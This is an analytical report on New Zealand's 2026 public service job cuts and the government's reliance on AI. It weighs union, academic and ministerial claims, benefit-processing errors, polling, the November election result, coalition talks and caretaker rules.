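The union, however, said the same proposal would abolish 1,187 permanent roles and make staff apply for jobs in the new structure, according to News Wire's *MCERT super-ministry proposes 400 job cuts before election* (2026). Both accounts can be accurate, because few people need to leave overall but most would have to compete for a place. Some experienced staff might go elsewhere rather than wait until February for an answer.

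Because of the vacancies, the ministry had also been working with about 1,310 people since before the proposal. Lightfoot had deliberately left posts empty to reduce redundancies. If the empty posts have harmed the ministry's work, the harm has already begun, and the new structure would make it permanent. Duane Leo made that argument for the union when he said the cuts would "bake in" severe understaffing.

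Lightfoot gave money as the reason. The ministry has to save $50 million a year by 2028/29 and absorb cuts inherited from the agencies it replaced. The deadline matches the last of the general budget cuts of 2%, 5% and 5%, so the $50 million is probably the ministry's share of them. At the average public service salary, cutting 400 posts would save about $41 million a year, most of the $50 million. The inherited cuts may help explain why the ministry is losing 24% of its roles when the general cuts add up to 12%.

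According to the union, the proposal warned that with fewer staff the ministry could not do as much work "in the same way". Leo took this to mean work would stop. It could also mean the ministry intends to do as much work by different methods, as ministers had promised. Lightfoot said the ministry would combine related work and shared services, and staff would move between teams. Neither he nor the union publicly named a programme that would end or an AI system that would take over any of the work. The ministry was due to make its final decisions in early December.

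### Inland Revenue's 20%

The union said on 7 October that Inland Revenue's budget would fall by 20% over three years and that hundreds of jobs were at risk. That is much more than the general cuts, and the union's public summary doesn't explain the difference. Temporary funding or rising costs could account for it. If pay and prices rose by 3% a year, a department that needed $100 million at the start would need about $109 million three years later to do the same work. After a 12% cut it would have $88 million, nearly 20% less than it needed. The same calculation applies to any department that has to cover its own pay rises.

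No one can yet say what Inland Revenue would stop doing. Its leaders were to put proposals to their minister by the end of the year, according to Scoop's *Public Service Association*, a list of the union's releases. The union did not mention any AI system that might replace staff. Inland Revenue is better placed than most departments to automate because it has already replaced its main tax system. But most of its recent recruits were hired to collect unpaid tax. If it cut those jobs before software could do the work, the government could lose more in revenue than it saved in salaries.

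Ngā Taonga, the national film and sound archive, faces losing a third of its staff. The union quotes the archive as expecting some work to "reduce, slow down or stop". The union predicts that the archive will collect fewer new films and recordings.

### Have other services held up?

Ministers could point to a better record than the union's list suggests. In 2024 the government set nine public targets for 2030. One was to cut the number of households in emergency housing, mostly motels, by 75%, and ministers announced in early 2025 that they had met it five years early. MSD, which pays for that housing, met the target soon after losing hundreds of staff. But the result doesn't clearly show that service held up, because the government had also tightened the rules on who could get a place. Some of the fall came from people moving into permanent homes, and some may have come from the ministry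 turning people away.

MSD's checks may also have done some good. If 80% of the people who replied had a change to report, many of them had probably been receiving the wrong amount. The checks are meant to find these errors, and correcting them can raise a payment as well as lower it. The ministry has not said how many payments went up.

Goldsmith defended the cuts more broadly. When the Labour MP Arena Williams said in a radio debate in September that even department heads didn't know what they would have to cut next, he replied that the government had "cut waste" and that there had been an enormous amount of it. Roche's reviewers did find duplicated IT projects, which supports his claim that there was waste but doesn't show that the jobs already cut were wasteful.

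The core public service had also barely shrunk since the change of government. Services that held up did so while total staffing was almost unchanged, which is little evidence of how they would manage with 8,700 fewer people.

Satisfaction surveys would probably miss failures like these. The Public Service Commission's Kiwis Count survey asks a sample of the public about services they have used. MSD's errors affected at most about 31,000 people, or roughly six in every thousand New Zealanders, which would barely change a national average.

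The ministry's own reporting didn't reveal the errors quickly either. In August, Luxon and Upston both assured Parliament that no benefits had been cut, and News Wire reported that the ministry contradicted them within days. The ministry could not immediately say how many people the backlog had affected, and had to check about 51,000 files one at a time to find out. A minister who saw no sign of trouble in the regular reports could have been sincerely mistaken.

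### The back office and the front line

The benefit errors show how back-office cuts could harm services, as the Public Service Commission had warned ministers they might. Back-office staff check bills against the policy behind them, forecast workloads and test email systems. Mistakes in this work stopped people's payments and left front-line staff to handle the resulting phone calls. MSD's review recommended better checks after a change goes live and independent scrutiny of its workload forecasts, both of which take back-office staff time.

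Nobody has shown that MSD cut the people who should have caught these mistakes. But ministers want most of the 8,700 job cuts to come from this kind of work, and the Commission had warned that cutting it carelessly could also slow the uptake of new technology.

The union chose its examples and had no reason to look for offices that had lost staff and coped. Its examples can show how a cut leads to a failure, as the arithmetic of the earthquake shifts does, but not how often this happens. The timing also limits what they can show, because the first budget cut took effect only in July 2026, after the benefit checks had gone wrong, and the two larger cuts are still to come. A fairer test would compare error rates and waiting times in departments that cut deeply with those in departments that did not, starting before the cuts.

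The union has proposed a law that would help with part of this. As the PSA explained in October, public bodies would have to carry out a "public good test" before any major restructure, assessing the effects on services, staff workloads and groups such as Māori and disabled people. The criteria it listed do not include the money saved or what else the government could do with it, so the test as described would assess the harms of a restructure more carefully than the benefits. Nor do they include a later check on whether the assessment was right.

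## Who took the union's side, and what did the election decide?

The union proposed its public good test late in a campaign it had launched in Auckland on 25 June 2026. At the launch, it asked the next government for five things. Two were about the plan. The union wanted ministers to reverse the job cuts and drop the target of 1% of the population, and it wanted AI to make public servants more productive instead of replacing them. The other three covered health funding, employment law and pay equity, which means paying jobs done mostly by women as much as comparable jobs done mostly by men.

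### The union's poll

On the day of the launch, the union published a poll it had commissioned from the research firm Talbot Mills. According to the PSA, 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to use AI to do the work of some of the public servants who would lose their jobs.

The union attached the results to its release, which leaves out the question's wording, the number of people who answered, and how many were in favour or unsure. The 53% opposed means little without those details. Opponents would have had a wide lead if 30% had supported the plan and 17% had been unsure, but the country would have been almost evenly split if 45% had supported it. A typical national poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which would put the real share between 50% and 56%.

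The union also described the result in two ways that mean different things. It first said that most people "do not believe" AI can replace public servants, and then that 53% "reject" the plan. Someone who thinks AI could process benefit forms well might still reject the plan because it puts people out of work. According to the heading, the public had rejected the government's "AI excuse", a stronger claim that would require people to have judged the ministers' motives.

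A better poll would have asked half the sample about cutting 8,700 posts and the other half about cutting them with AI doing some of the work. The difference between the two groups' answers would show whether AI made the cuts more or less acceptable. An earlier Talbot Mills poll can't show this because it was about employment law and the firm finished it before ministers announced the plan, according to Newstalk ZB's *New polling reveals what Kiwis really think*.

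### Three scholars who shared the union's doubts

Barbara Allen, Jonathan Boston and Michael Macaulay, the Victoria University of Wellington scholars who had called the plan a bet on AI, reached much the same view as the union but did not share its stake in the number of jobs. They wrote in the week of the announcement, before the union's June statement.

Allen and colleagues were most concerned that ministers wanted to do several difficult things at once. Cutting permanent staff would reduce what departments could do themselves, spending less on consultants would reduce outside help, and mergers would break up teams that knew how things worked. Allen and colleagues expected departments to run short of expertise just when they needed more of it to choose and supervise AI systems. They feared that the companies selling AI might then become "the new public service", with departments unable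 to manage without them.

They also doubted that restructuring would help, since governments had tried it so often. They cited research by Annika Naschitzki, who counted 484 public sector restructures between 2018 and 2021, or about 120 a year. The count doesn't show that the restructures failed, but it makes it hard to present another one as a new idea.

Their objection to the 1% target is less convincing. They pointed out that the public service had 88,000 posts in 1985, when the population was 3.3 million, and 35,000 in 1995, when it was 3.67 million. The share fell from 2.7% of the population to just under 1%. But Willis's comparison went back only to the early 1990s, so both claims could be right. Part of the fall came from reforms that moved forestry and other commercial work out of departments, so the ratio depends heavily on which work a government counts as public service.

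Some of the scholars' points support the ministers. They accepted that narrow trials of AI had produced promising results. They also said that many of the newer posts were in support functions such as IT, legal services and personnel, and that only 5.7% of public servants were policy analysts, which fits the ministers' complaint about the back office. Their comment article had no new measurements of AI, and it called for more in-house expertise without saying how the government should pay for it.

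### Did the union go easier on Labour?

Audrey Young, a political journalist at the New Zealand Herald, thought the union's anger depended on who was in power. In *The union that doesn't stand up for its members*, David Farrar (2026), a political commentator who founded a polling firm, quoted her column at length and agreed with it. He added that the union put party ahead of principle.

Young compared two statements by Duane Leo. In May 2026, Leo called the government's plan an "act of wilful destruction". In August 2023, when a Labour government was looking for about $4 billion in savings, he said the union understood that "savings need to be found". Young wrote that Labour's cuts were "even deeper" and suggested the union might as well affiliate to the Labour Party.

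| | Labour, August 2023 | National-led government, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total savings | about $4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Cut to most affected agencies' budgets | 1% or 2% | 2%, then 5%, then another 5% |
| Target for job cuts | none mentioned by the union | about 8,700 posts |

Labour wanted to save more money in total, but it asked each agency to cut much less. The figures for the budget cuts come from the PSA's *Public Service Workers Must Help Identify Savings*, the 2023 release that Young quoted. The first 2% cut in the 2026 plan saves only $424 million over four years, so most of Labour's $4 billion probably came from elsewhere, unless its cut covered many more organisations. The 2026 plan was far more threatening to a public servant worried about keeping a job. Labour had also told chief executives to consult the unions, so the union had good reason to react differently to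 the two plans.

But the 2023 release was also friendlier to Labour than it needed to be. Leo said only that the union was "hopeful" no jobs would go, which means Labour had not promised this. He still called Labour's announcement "a more responsible response", and in the same release he attacked National and ACT for "reckless" promises of tax cuts. The union used "reckless" again in the heading of its response to the May 2026 plan. If the union had been concerned only with jobs, it could have asked Labour for a guarantee without criticising the opposition.

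The union doesn't seem to have answered Young directly, but its campaign launch, less than three weeks after Farrar's post, was a reply of sorts. The union said openly that the government had to go and called it "the most anti-worker government in decades". Young accepted that this government was more hostile to unions than a Labour one would be. Public servants have to serve whichever government is in office, but their union doesn't, and it is normal for a union to oppose a government that makes life harder for its members. Ministers could reasonably treat the union's releases as campaign material, but they would still have to answer the claims in them.

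### What the parties promised

The union also put pressure on Labour. In a fiscal strategy published on 23 August, Labour called strong public services an investment in the country's future. The PSA (2026) responded the same day by asking Labour to commit clearly to reversing the cuts. Fitzsimons said National was relying on "mergers and AI" to justify dismissing public servants, and she wanted Labour to say that it would not do the same.

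Labour does not appear to have promised before the election to reverse the cuts, and it had reason to be cautious. Hipkins had objected to the target but not to the wider aim of a more integrated public service. A promise to reverse the cuts would also have obliged Labour to find nearly $600 million a year elsewhere.

The Greens took the union's side. On 15 October they announced at its Wellington office that they would reverse the plan to cut 8,700 posts. The PSA called this a necessary step towards rebuilding public services. The choice of venue did not weaken Young's argument, although the Greens benefited from it rather than Labour.

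On the other side, Willis kept arguing that using AI more would improve productivity and give taxpayers better value, Newstalk ZB reported. ACT wanted faster cuts. New Zealand First belonged to the government that set the target, so it shared responsibility for the plan. The Opportunity Party, a centrist party with no seats in Parliament before the election, campaigned on other subjects.

### The ministers who lost their seats

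The election on 7 November removed both ministers who had presented the plan. New Zealanders cast one vote for a local MP and another for a party. The party vote normally determines a party's total number of seats, and if its local MPs don't fill them all, people from its list take the rest. National won more local seats than its party vote entitled it to, so it got no list MPs (Manhire, 2026, *Who won the 2026 election?*). Willis and Goldsmith both needed a list seat, as did Chris Bishop, who had overseen the new merged ministry.

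This was bad luck as much as a judgement on the three of them, but whoever takes over will have to defend a target that someone else chose. The Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026) quotes Farrar, who thought National had other MPs who could become competent ministers, but distinguished competence from the ability to push through a "transformational policy agenda". The plan is an agenda of that kind.

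Two days after the election, David Seymour said that National's claim to the finance portfolio was "no longer tenable", according to News Wire's *Seymour says National's finance claim no longer tenable* (2026). Luxon insisted that a National MP would hold it. The outcome matters for the plan because the finance minister controls agencies' budgets, and Seymour has wanted deeper cuts than Willis made.

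### Sixty-five seats out of 130

On election night the three governing parties seemed to have won 67 of 131 seats, a narrow majority. The official count on 27 November took two seats from National and left the three parties with 65 of 130, one short of a majority. The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026) lists the seats won by the parties in the talks.

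| Party | Seats | Position on the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | Set the target of 55,000 |
| ACT | 13 | Wanted faster cuts |
| New Zealand First | 12 | Belonged to the government that set the target |
| Opportunity | 7 | Not among its reported demands |
| All other parties | 58 | Greens would reverse the cuts; Labour called the target arbitrary |

Even with Opportunity, the other parties would also have 65 seats, too few to govern. They would need New Zealand First, which Labour has ruled out. The result therefore leaves no obvious way to form a government that would reverse the cuts.

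The result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the plan. National's share of the vote fell by almost nine percentage points from 2023, which might suggest that voters disliked what the government had done. But its two partners gained six seats between them, and one of them wanted to cut the public service faster. People also voted on the cost of living, health, Māori rights and other issues. The union had asked voters to change the government, and the governing parties fell one seat short of staying in power.

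### What the coalition talks could mean for the target

Luxon had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign. He changed his mind after the election and opened formal talks once the final result was out, telling reporters they would take "as long as it takes", according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). He met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November.

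Mills (2026) reported in *Coalition talks* that by 5 December staff from the four parties had begun to talk, but most of the leaders had not held formal conversations. The talks had effectively stalled while National waited for recounts in two local seats, Wairarapa and Hamilton East, according to Oliver (2026) in *How are coalition talks going?*. National thought the recounts were unlikely to change the result. New Zealand First and Opportunity had not spoken at all, and nobody expected a deal before Christmas.

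None of Opportunity's reported demands concerns the 55,000 target. Its minimum conditions include competition policy, lobbying and bottom trawling. It also wants the government to leave the Waitangi Tribunal alone. The tribunal hears Māori claims against the Crown, and ACT had campaigned to wind it up. *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) reports that Wong did not want Winston Peters, the New Zealand First leader, to be foreign minister. With so much else to settle, the parties could easily agree on a government without discussing the number of public servants.

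Opportunity has a reason to raise the subject. Oliver (2026) noted in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that the party's support was concentrated in left-leaning parts of Wellington. Most departments have their head offices in the capital, so the back-office cuts would probably fall heavily on the party's voters. Two-thirds of its supporters had wanted it to side with the left. It could ask for a later deadline, such as the 2031 date officials recommended, which would let National keep the target and give AI more time to prove useful. There is no sign yet that Opportunity has asked for a later date.

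The union may have better prospects on pay equity. Opportunity wants to restore the 2020 rules, a position close to one of the union's five requests and directly opposed to that of the governing parties. A coalition deal could therefore give the union some of what it wants on pay equity while leaving the job cuts in place.

Opportunity could also stay out of government and abstain on the votes that keep a government in office, including votes on the Budget. Young has suggested this as its most workable choice. The governing parties would then win those votes by 65 to 58, but Opportunity would have less say over policy. Such a government could probably keep the target, since all its parties were in the government that set it.

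If one of the recounts favoured National, the three parties could govern alone with 66 seats to 64. On paper, that would be the easiest outcome for the plan, but a single MP crossing the floor could defeat the government.

Richard Shaw, a politics professor at Massey University, suggested after election night that a government leaning further right might cut the public service again. He said this when the three parties still seemed to have a majority. A government that needs Opportunity would find it harder to agree on further cuts.

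The country may also have to vote again. The head of the Electoral Commission has said it could organise a second election in six weeks, so one called on 6 February could take place on 20 March 2027. A Horizon poll of 1,127 people in early December found that 47% wanted a second election. Support was highest among Green and Labour voters, who have the most to gain from it.

### What ministers may do in the meantime

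Until a new government takes office, the old one stays on as a caretaker. It keeps its full legal powers but by convention limits how it uses them. The Cabinet Manual, the Cabinet Office's guide for ministers on conducting government business, distinguishes carrying out earlier decisions from making new ones.

A caretaker government may usually carry out a policy that it settled before the election. Cabinet considered the 55,000 target in May, so departments can keep shrinking towards it. On new policies, controversial matters and decisions that would bind a later government, ministers should first try to wait. If they can't, they should make a temporary arrangement or, if that is also impossible, consult other parties to check whether a majority of Parliament supports them. Caretaker ministers could not properly lower the target further, as Roche had been open to doing, without the support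 of Opportunity or another party outside the coalition.

The difficult cases are old decisions that become hard to undo once carried out, and the manual advises that it "may be appropriate" to consult other parties about them. Leaving a vacancy open fits the convention easily because the next government can fill it. But if a team of specialists is dismissed, they may have found other jobs or moved to Australia by the time a new minister wants them back. The convention did not stop the Public Service Commission from proposing cuts to its own digital unit four days after the election, though a proposal is easier to withdraw than a dismissal.

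Chief executives are supposed to apply the same principles to decisions that the law leaves to them. But the manual says there are "no hard and fast rules", and the prime minister has the final say on how the convention applies. A union that thought a department had gone too far would have to persuade Luxon, whose government set the target.

The budget cuts continue while the talks go on. Departments are already working with 2% less money, and the first of the two 5% cuts is due in July 2027. A new government that wanted to soften that cut would need to decide by about the time of the 2027 Budget. If the talks fail, the country votes again in late March, and the next talks are as slow as these, ministers could have only a few weeks to decide.
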